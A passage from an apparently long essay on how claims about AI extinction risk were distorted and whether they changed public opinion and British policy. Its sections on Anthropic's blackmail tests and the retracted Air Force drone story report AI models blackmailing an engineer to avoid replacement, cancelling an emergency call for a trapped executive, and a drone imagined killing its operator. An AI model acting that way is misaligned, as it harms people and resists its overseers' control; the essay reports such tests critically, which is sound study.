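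He then considered a country outside the agreement that was building a large cluster of chips. Governments, he wrote, should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of one. (The line that a reporter took to the White House, about everyone on Earth dying, came from elsewhere in the article.)

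On social media this became "bomb the data centres", which leaves out who would do the bombing, which data centres they would target, and what would have to happen first. In an essay that June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the restrictions some campaigners wanted as extending to airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. Yudkowsky's article had presented nuclear war as a danger that governments should be prepared to risk, but Andreessen's wording made it sound like one of the proposed measures.

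Yudkowsky soon published a clarification. He wrote that he had not meant that anyone should use nuclear weapons first, or use them on data centres, and that he would have said so very clearly if he had. In a TED talk that April, he fitted the proposal and its conditions into one sentence, saying that countries would risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. But a four-word slogan is easier to remember, and people who had heard only the slogan had no reason to look for a clarification.

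Yudkowsky's defenders also shorten his argument, saying he was only describing how governments enforce any treaty. That is milder than what he wrote, because the airstrike in his article would hit a country outside the agreement, and treaties do not normally bind countries that refuse to join. Bombing such a country would be closer to starting a preventive war than to enforcing a treaty.

"Bomb the data centres" therefore simplifies the proposal if people understand that it refers to states acting as a last resort, but distorts it if they take it as a call for sabotage. The difference became more serious in 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry insiders, including Chris Lehane of OpenAI, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". An online newsletter account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone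 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that is far from enough to show that the book, or any slogan, caused the attack.

Yudkowsky is partly responsible for the short version. He wrote explicitly about force because he thought it dishonest to propose a law and hide how it would be enforced. He could also have expected that an airstrike mentioned in a news magazine article would be the part people repeated.

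### The drone that killed its operator

In late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of testing AI for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's online summary quoted him at length under a heading about whether Skynet had arrived. He said that an AI-controlled drone had learned in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles, earning points for each one. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, and the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders.

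The story spread around the world on 1 June. Vice reported in its headline that an AI drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test, and other outlets published similar headlines. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. By 2 June, Hamilton had told the society that he "misspoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which the Air Force had never carried out. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

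The newspapers had retold the story fairly accurately. They repeated what the society had published, and the society had quoted Colonel Hamilton. The error began when Hamilton described something imaginary in the past tense, as something he and his colleagues had done. A reader who checked the news against its source would have found a close match, so the check would not have revealed the error.

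The story neatly illustrates instrumental convergence. Specialists had used imaginary cases like it for years and presented them as imaginary. Carlsmith had called even a real experiment, the game of hide and seek, a toy case. But this story looked like independent confirmation because an officer in charge of AI testing appeared to be reporting a result.

This correction was the fastest and clearest of the four because the man who had made the claim withdrew it. Vice rewrote its headline, and later reports led with the denial. Nobody knows how many people who saw the original story also saw the correction. The denial was also slightly muddled, because an Air Force spokeswoman suggested that people had taken the colonel's remarks out of context, but the society had published a long quotation that made the context clear. This inconsistency could feed suspicions of a cover-up among people already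 inclined to them.

### From blackmail to murder

Anthropic published the first results of its blackmail test in May 2025, in a long technical report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at an invented company and learned from emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

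In the same passage, Anthropic said its researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. It also reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as sending pleas to the people making the decision.

The headlines mentioned the blackmail but not that the company was fictional. TechCrunch's headline described the model turning to blackmail "when engineers try to take it offline", which reads like an account of a real event at Anthropic. The BBC's described it resorting to blackmail "if told it will be removed". Both articles gave a fair account, explaining further down that the scenario was fictional, but people who saw only the headlines missed this.

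In June, Anthropic's researchers published a fuller study of 16 models from several companies. Most of the models blackmailed someone at least sometimes, and the highest rate was 96%, which Fortune put in its headline. That figure is the share of runs in one scenario, which the researchers had built to test whether blackmail was possible at all, so it doesn't measure how often an AI system would do this in an office. The researchers wrote that they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

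The artificial set-up did not necessarily exaggerate the danger. In one variation, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It chose blackmail 55% of the time when its written reasoning described the situation as real, compared with 6.5% when it described the situation as a test. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what drives a model's behaviour, but this result is evidence against the idea that the model chose blackmail only because it recognised the scenario as fictional.

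In a more extreme scenario from the study, the executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs. The researchers called this set-up extremely contrived and included it to see whether there was any limit to what the models would do.

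Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety for more than 300,000 subscribers, published one about the blackmail experiment, but it flopped at first. He told an audience of video-makers in Berkeley that he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and that the video reached 10 million views. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported the talk, he based the new word on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, presumably the trapped executive.

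"Murder" describes letting an imaginary man suffocate about as well as "blackmail" describes the imaginary threat, so Spartz did not invent the claim. But he used the least realistic result in the study to advertise the whole study. The new title left the video's caveats in place, so viewers may have learned as much about the set-up as before. Far more people see a title than watch the video, though, and those who saw only the title learned only that an AI had something to do with murder. One video with two titles can't prove that the word made the difference, because YouTube's recommendations can revive an old video for many reasons.

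The Inquirer's own summary instead understates the result. It describes an experiment in which a chatbot "suggested it could resort to blackmail", but in most runs of Anthropic's test the model actually made the threat.

Spartz has since moved from news about AI companies towards narrative videos, some of which imagine how a superhuman AI could take over the world. He said stories bring out "the most primal caveman emotion". If he presents the videos as stories, they are in one respect less misleading than his most successful title, because nobody will mistake them for a research finding.

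### Where the errors came in

| Claim | Main change | Who made it | What happened to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers | Half of the answers to one question became half of a profession, and disempowerment disappeared | Harris and Raskin | Critics published it within weeks, but the talk's own page does not include it |
| Bomb the data centres | The agreement, the governments and the conditions disappeared | Social media users and opponents | Yudkowsky clarified his meaning, mostly to people who already followed him |
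| The drone | A thought experiment became a test | The colonel | He withdrew the claim, and news outlets reported it |
| Blackmail | The fictional set-up disappeared, and blackmail became murder | Headline writers and Spartz | Anthropic had published the limits with the results |

Specialists did not make the largest error in any of these cases, but they supplied material that was easy to misuse. AI Impacts asked a question whose answer was inconsistent with its other results, and Yudkowsky wrote a sentence that could be used as a headline. The blackmail researchers looked for the worst behaviour they could produce, which is a sensible way to test a product but gives a poor description of it. The error in the drone story came from an official whom reporters had good reason to trust on that subject.

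The changes give some support to two of the three explanations for how the argument spread. Three of the claims came to resemble familiar films more closely, with a machine that kills whoever tries to switch it off or a majority of its makers expecting the worst, as we would expect if the audience was already prepared. The claim about researchers also owed much to two well-known interpreters and their aeroplane analogy. Company interests explain less, because although Anthropic gained publicity from the blackmail test, it published the caveats that other people removed.

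Some errors about the surveys, the treaty and the blackmail test understated the risk, although none is known to have reached an audience like that of Spartz's video. Such errors may be more common than they look. People who dislike a warning have a reason to check it, as Mitchell and Sundin did, but few people have a reason to write an article about a reassuring mistake about a median. A collection of famous errors will therefore contain too many exaggerations to be representative. To find out how often each kind of error occurs, researchers would need to take a random sample, such as every tenth news article that cited the 2022 survey, and check each article against the exact survey question it used.

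## Whether exposure changed public opinion

Spartz's "murder" video got ten million views, but a view count doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Experiments can measure this, at least among people who agree to take part, and repeated polls can track opinion across a country. The experiments mostly find that a warning about existential risk has some effect on people who have just read or heard it. The polls provide much weaker evidence that the warnings of 2023 persuaded the public.

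### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group whose founder later estimated that it had converted 1.8 million people, tested seven articles and videos in April 2023. Fifty American volunteers read or watched each one, and ranked three events that could cause human extinction in the next century before and after doing so. The share who ranked AI higher afterwards ranged from about 30% to 52% across the items. It was highest for a piece from the Economist, followed by items from CNBC, CNN and Time (an article by Yudkowsky) at 48%, and lowest for two from Fox News.

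These figures are probably too high because there was no control group. Participants who had just read that AI might end humanity could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear when they got the same question about extinction again. A control group that read about something else would have shown how many people change their list simply because they are asked twice.

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets had more effect, as the trusted-intermediaries view predicts. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But each outlet carried different material, so the difference in effect could come from the content, the length or the people who appeared in it. Even the two Time articles had different effects. Yudkowsky's raised readers' average estimate of the risk by 11 percentage points, the most of any item,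 while the one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4, among the lowest. The Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as the Economist item did.

The samples were also tiny. With 50 people, a result of 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing readers of the same article who trusted the outlet with those who did not would have been more informative.

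The answers people gave before they read anything may be the most useful part of the study. The share of participants who mentioned AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9% in the December 2022 round to 12.3% in the April 2023 round. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%, because 12.3 is 178% of 6.9. GPT-4, the podcasts and the pause letter all came between the two rounds, so any of them could help explain the increase.

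Greg Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a much longer exposure, at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, raising common objections, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered the same survey before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers' estimates changed most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument raising theirs and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

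This fits Klapper's old point that people are easiest to influence on subjects where they have no opinion to defend. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the average attendee already put the risk at about 50% before anyone spoke. Only about half of the attendees completed both surveys. Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study, so some attendees may have given the answer he wanted, although they answered anonymously. The organisers asked about prior knowledge only at the end, when people who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they had known very little beforehand. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

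### Headlines and the distraction charge

Larger experiments with a control group find smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while the control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the result.

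The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about a fifteenth of the scale's range. In the third experiment, ratings also rose by 0.31 on a ten-point version of the same question, but this rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. So a few headlines alone can change people's answers slightly. But the experiments measured opinion immediately after reading, and real readers see such headlines among many others.

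The main purpose of the experiments was to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as Whittaker, Bender and Hanna have argued in different ways. The results were mixed but gave the charge little support:

- In the first experiment, the existential headlines increased concern about AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 on the five-point scale.
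- In the second, they reduced people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction.
- In the third and largest, that reduction did not appear.

Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

However, participants could give every danger a high rating, but the distraction argument is about what happens when people have to choose. The first two experiments also asked for rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi based their main test on the ratings. The critics had regulators and newspapers in mind at least as much as the public. A regulator with a small staff may have to drop one subject to take up another, even if ordinary people can worry about both.

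### The same question since 2023

Comparable data on attitudes to AI over many years are rare because most surveys are done only once, according to the research group Our World in Data. The best series on fear of extinction comes from the polling firm YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When | Very or somewhat concerned |
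|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The two polls from April 2023 test whether the question was loaded. The first poll's 20,810 respondents had already answered a question that mentioned the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. It asked about the end of humanity from any cause before it mentioned AI, let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it, and listed AI with eight other threats, but the total did not change.

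But the second poll also shows how easily people say they are concerned. Some 46% worried about AI ending the human race, while only 43% worried about the human race ending at all, which is inconsistent because the first worry implies the second. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

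YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) is a poll from 20 November, after Hinton had left Google, hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, and the British government had held its summit at Bletchley Park. The share who were concerned had slipped to 43%. The drop is small enough to be mostly chance, but there is no sign of the rise one would expect if those events had persuaded many people. Concern then fell further, but YouGov (2025) found that it recovered from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

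The series starts too late to show how ChatGPT affected public opinion. By the first poll, people had been using the chatbot for four months, Yudkowsky had appeared on two of his three podcasts, and the pause letter was on front pages. Monmouth's figure of 55% from January 2023 can't serve as an earlier data point, because Monmouth asked a different question and did so by telephone.

The closest thing to a baseline is a broader question from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023. It was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Pew ran its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its 2023 survey around the start of August, so nearly all of the change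 happened within eight months.

The Bass model produces this pattern, a jump followed by a plateau, when outside influence dominates. But ChatGPT spread during the same eight months in which most of the famous warnings appeared, so the timing can't separate their effects. The question is also about daily life, so someone who worries about deepfakes or their job would give the same answer as someone who expects extinction.

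### Either side of the extinction statement

Two polls by the think tank Rethink Priorities come closer to isolating the effect of the scientists' warnings. In April, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried, in daily life, about the negative effects of AI. It asked another 2,407 the same question on 2 and 3 June, just after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Hinton's resignation and Altman's appearance before the Senate also came between the two polls, a period with more warnings from well-known people than most of 2023.

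Worry barely changed. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 71% to 68%. A randomly chosen person from the June poll would be more worried than one from the earlier poll 52% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. Three days is little time for a statement to affect opinion, and the two-step flow predicts a delay while people talk to each other. But Hinton had been in the news for a month by then, and YouGov's figure for November, nearly six months later, was no higher.

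In the June poll, 59% of people agreed with the statement itself and 26% disagreed. Nobody had asked the same question in April, so this result is not evidence that the signatories persuaded them. The poll shows that people will agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority while hardly worrying about AI from day to day.

Their estimates of the risk were just as hard to interpret. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, and the mean was 26%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Taken at face value, the typical American was more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, who put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5%. Someone who believed there was a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone this century would presumably worry more than "a little". Rethink Priorities warned that people may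 not fully understand what such percentages imply.

### Why 46% and 73% are not a trend

In September 2026, weeks after Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's figure in 2023 was 46%. Some of the increase may be real, but nobody can tell how much, because the two questions differ in several ways. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, which need not end the human race, and people could agree that AI "could potentially" pose one even if they thought it unlikely.

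Other polls from the same period produced very different numbers. The Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI eventually destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a car crash to extinction. Three months earlier, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) had found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

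| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | They are concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | They agree with the extinction statement | 59% |
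| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune (Politico poll) | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Poll figures from April 2023 range from 4% to 46%, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each cite a true number from that month and give very different pictures of public opinion. Plotting Monmouth's 55%, YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% on one chart would also make fear of AI appear to fall sharply in the weeks when the podcasts and the pause letter came out, which probably did not happen.

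Rethink Priorities noted in its April report that a person who says he is "concerned" about extinction may mean that he thinks it probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that he often worries about it. How a poll describes AI also affects the answers. Monmouth told respondents that AI involves computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities left out that phrase, offered more possible answers, and found that 48% expected more good than harm.

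Polls that ask about the same sentence may still not be comparable. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of voters agreed with the extinction statement, 11 points more than in Rethink Priorities' poll a month earlier. The two firms recruited people differently, and YouGov surveyed voters while Rethink Priorities estimated the views of all adults.

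Pollsters also differ in whether they offer "not sure" as an answer. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose it when Pew includes it in questions about AI. In Quinnipiac's question about human survival, only about 2% gave no opinion. Some of the 73% might have said "not sure" if it had been offered.

Comparing polls from the same pollster is safer, and Quinnipiac has asked a different question more than once. According to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans said in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, the figure was 53%. Coxon's posts and a summer of alarming incidents came between those two polls, with no visible effect on what people expected for themselves.

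### Belief without priority

People can believe that AI may end humanity and still care more about other issues, such as the price of food. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, then only about 2% thought it likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction, hardly more than the one in 17 among all voters. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people treated it as a leading political issue.

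A person can care a great deal about his third most important issue, so the claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical as long as people do not see AI affecting their own lives. Voters may also doubt that any politician could do much about it. Or many of them may not have meant what they told pollsters. A person loses nothing by answering "likely" about a subject he has not thought about, and the alien invasion figure suggests that people often do this.

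According to agenda-setting research, heavy coverage should raise an issue's salience more than it changes beliefs. By mid-2026, AI had been in the news almost constantly for more than three years, but it still had very little salience as a voting issue. The Argument's poll has no counterpart from early 2023, so salience may have risen from almost nothing, but the coverage clearly did not turn AI into a leading concern. The coverage may have made AI come to mind when people think about extinction, as the rise in the Observatory's figure from 6.9% to 12.3% suggests.

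### A new political divide

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Unless concern fell sharply among moderates, it was probably higher in the country as a whole than in 2023.

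Liberals and conservatives saw the same product releases and incidents, so events alone cannot explain why only one group became more afraid. The influence of political leaders is an obvious possible explanation. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and made AI development a priority, and his supporters may have adopted his view while his opponents moved the other way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that Democrats were the more trusting party in late 2024, with 56% confident that AI would act in the public interest. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that by September 2026, 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

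If this reading is right, the trusted messengers who mattered were party leaders, not the scientists and podcast hosts of 2023. Liberals may also simply have come to dislike an industry that a president they oppose was promoting, and then agreed with any criticism of it that a pollster suggested. The divide is far from complete, since 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

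The split may have started earlier in 2026. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That poll did not name AI, so its overall figure of 41% does not belong in the series.

### The three explanations against the polls

If trusted intermediaries changed people's beliefs, concern should have risen some time after they took up the argument. National polls show no such rise between April and November 2023. This is fairly strong evidence that Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement did not make the country as a whole more afraid of extinction. It is much weaker evidence that podcasts had no effect. If, for example, 3% of American adults had heard one of Yudkowsky's interviews and a fifth of them had been convinced, about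 1.5 million people would have changed their minds, but national concern would have risen by only 0.6 percentage points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

The prepared-audience view does better on timing. Concern was already high in the first polls of 2023, and Pew's broader measure jumped once and stayed up. There is also some support for it in YouGov's second April poll, where 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But age could explain much of that gap. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as people aged 65 and older, and younger people probably used the tools more. (Monmouth had found the reverse three months earlier, with older people more worried, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between pollsters.)

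The share of people who feared extinction dropped by about six points between November 2023 and March 2025, even though AI systems improved a great deal and many more people used them. Seeing what the technology can do does not by itself make people more afraid, and regular use may reassure them. By June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one.

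When concern recovered in 2025, many other complaints about AI rose too. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would affect society negatively went from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was still 46% in spring 2026 (YouGov 2026). More people were also very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* described the same turn in surveys by Gallup and Bentley University. After two years of improving attitudes, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. In those surveys, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% (Gallup 2026).

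The question about extinction may therefore partly measure people's general mood about AI. Someone angry about jobs and fake videos may also say they are concerned about extinction, without having heard anything new about it. This would explain why fear of extinction fell when attitudes improved and rose when they worsened. The mood may have changed less than these polls suggest, since Pew's measure of concern fell by only two points between 2023 and 2025. A review of the research, *What does the public think about AI?*, also found mixed evidence on how attitudes were changing.

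The polls offer little support for the money explanation. The main paid campaigns began only in 2025, roughly when YouGov's series recovered, but worries about deepfakes and creativity grew at the same time, and the campaigns are very unlikely to have caused all of that. Company interests are harder to rule out. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. Some people apparently distrust AI executives in general but still think their warnings are sincere.

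### What a panel could settle

All of these polls use a different sample of people each time. If 10% of the public became afraid and another 10% stopped being afraid, the polls would show no change. In a panel, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, so they can count both groups and look for what those people had seen or heard between interviews.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that interviewing the same people more than once is practical. The centre interviewed 1,241 Americans about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, keeping 93% of its original respondents. Among them, opposition to new data centres near their homes rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6. Comparing the two full samples, without matching each person's answers, gave almost the same increase but a margin of about 4.9. Over the same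 months, the average view of AI's effect on the United States hardly changed. But the correlation between people's two answers was only 0.64, so many people gave a different answer the second time. Some had changed their minds, and others had probably answered without much thought. A third interview would help to distinguish the two groups.

The Annenberg survey did not ask about extinction. A panel survey that did would need to use the same wording every time, state a period such as the next 50 years, and ask separately about people's most important issues. It would also need to record which shows and newsletters people follow, how often they use AI, which campaign advertisements they have seen, and how they vote. Researchers could then see whether concern rose most among followers of hosts who had discussed the subject, people who used new AI systems, or audiences that campaigns had paid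 to reach.

People who are already worried about AI may seek out podcasts about it, which would make the podcasts look persuasive even if they changed no one's mind. A survey that questioned the same people repeatedly would show whether the worry came first. Researchers could also pay a random half of a show's regular listeners to hear a particular episode, then question all of them again a month later. That would measure a host's effect on an audience that already trusts him, which no existing experiment has done.

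It is too late to set up such a study for 2023, and asking people now what they believed then would rely on the kind of memory that proved unreliable in Decatur. But YouGov draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the 20,810 people it questioned in early April 2023 have probably answered the extinction question again since. Comparing their answers could show who changed their minds after Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, but not who had already done so because of ChatGPT.

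## Who brought the argument to politicians

National polls aren't sensitive enough to detect the effect of a podcast that persuaded one listener in five. Influence on politicians can be easier to trace, because a government can change policy after a prime minister has one memorable meeting, and meetings leave records. But politicians seldom say where they got an idea, and when they do, they may have reasons to flatter the person they credit.

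Quotation is the easiest evidence of influence to check. If a politician uses a sentence that has only one possible source, the sentence must have reached him somehow, although it may not have changed what he did. A documented meeting shows that two people talked, but accounts of what they said usually come from the participants. The influence of staff is harder to trace because they write memos and bills that other people sign, though an aide who held a view before taking the job is likely to have passed it on. Timing helps when policy changes soon after a contact, but in spring 2023 so many events happened close together that timing shows little about cause. All of this evidence is weak without a plausible account of what the politician would have done otherwise.

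### Sunak's change of course

In March 2023, the British government published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. As Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, explained, ministers were reluctant to give rules for the industry the force of law or to set up a new regulator. Seven months later, the same government brought world leaders to Bletchley Park to discuss the technology's most extreme risks. The main steps in between were:

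- Mid-April: In the Financial Times, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, called for slowing down the race to "God-like AI".
- Late April: The government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, a team that would work on large AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT.
- 24 May: Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street.
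- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, and Sunak wrote on Twitter that the government was looking at it "very carefully".
- 7 June: On a visit to Washington, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.
- 18 June: The government named Hogarth as the taskforce's chair.

In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons*, Sunak said the three company heads came to tell him that AI was improving faster than even they had expected and would bring new risks that he would have to deal with. He thought about their warning overnight, and the next morning he told his team that world leaders needed their own meeting on the subject.

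TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives nearly the opposite account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting. In their version, the visitors were politely discussing economic opportunities when Sunak surprised them by bringing up the risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. If this is right, the meeting cannot have inspired the summit.

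Neither account is fully reliable. The meeting took place six days before the Center for AI Safety released its statement. Sunak may have heard about the statement early, since the organisers were already collecting signatures, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. Sunak also recalled that the three men had previously appeared together at a congressional hearing, but only Altman was at the Senate hearing that month. Sunak now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, was interviewing him. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that Anthropic has a "significant interest" in British policy. Sunak therefore has reason to remember the company heads as responsible people who raised the alarm.

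The only record from the day of the meeting is a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). According to the statement, the prime minister and the CEOs discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It does not identify who brought up existential threats.

Whichever account is right, company heads and scientists both reached Sunak within about a week, and voters had little to do with it. On the day Sunak announced the summit, Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims about an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" him into action. In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak says he wishes he had "spoken to the country more" about AI while he was in office, which suggests that he was not responding to public demand.

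Hogarth might have got the job without his essay. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government's announcement, did not mention it. The announcement praised the annual report on AI that he had co-written since 2018 and the companies he had founded. The person who posted *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* on a forum for effective altruists did mention the essay, introducing Hogarth as its author and as someone who seemed to take existential risk seriously. Any ministers who had read it would have known his views before they appointed him.

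Hogarth's influence is clearer after his appointment, when he reported directly to the prime minister. In April, the government had said the £100 million was for seizing AI's opportunities as well as making it safe. In June, Hogarth told researchers on Twitter that "we have £100m to spend on AI safety" and asked them to get in touch.

Two advisers did much of the remaining work. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped to design the taskforce that spring and led the summit negotiations, according to TIME. Henry de Zoete, a former education adviser, led the government's work on the summit and the institute that followed, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Newspapers had reported Clifford's remark about AI killing many people within two years. In the same interview, reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser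 warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), he passed on the scientists' warning about existential risk, which he described as something "the letter writers were talking about", and added his own concern about near-term dangers, such as recipes for biological weapons, which he called already "pretty scary".

Critics saw the taskforce's staff as the real cause of Sunak's change of course. The campaign group The Citizens complained in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that the taskforce was full of conflicts of interest and included several effective altruists. But most of these people joined after the change, so they help to explain the government's later actions, not Sunak's initial interest.

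By October, Sunak was repeating the extinction statement almost word for word, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that he also told the public there was no cause for alarm yet. In the same speech he said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", according to Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*. He did not adopt the laws that many people who made the extinction claim wanted.

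The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* lists more practical results, including a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain and an agreement that governments would test new models. The testing, however, depended on the companies' goodwill. British officials had asked for the underlying files of the most powerful models, but the companies refused, and officials later admitted privately to TIME that asking had been a mistake.

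### The White House and the Senate

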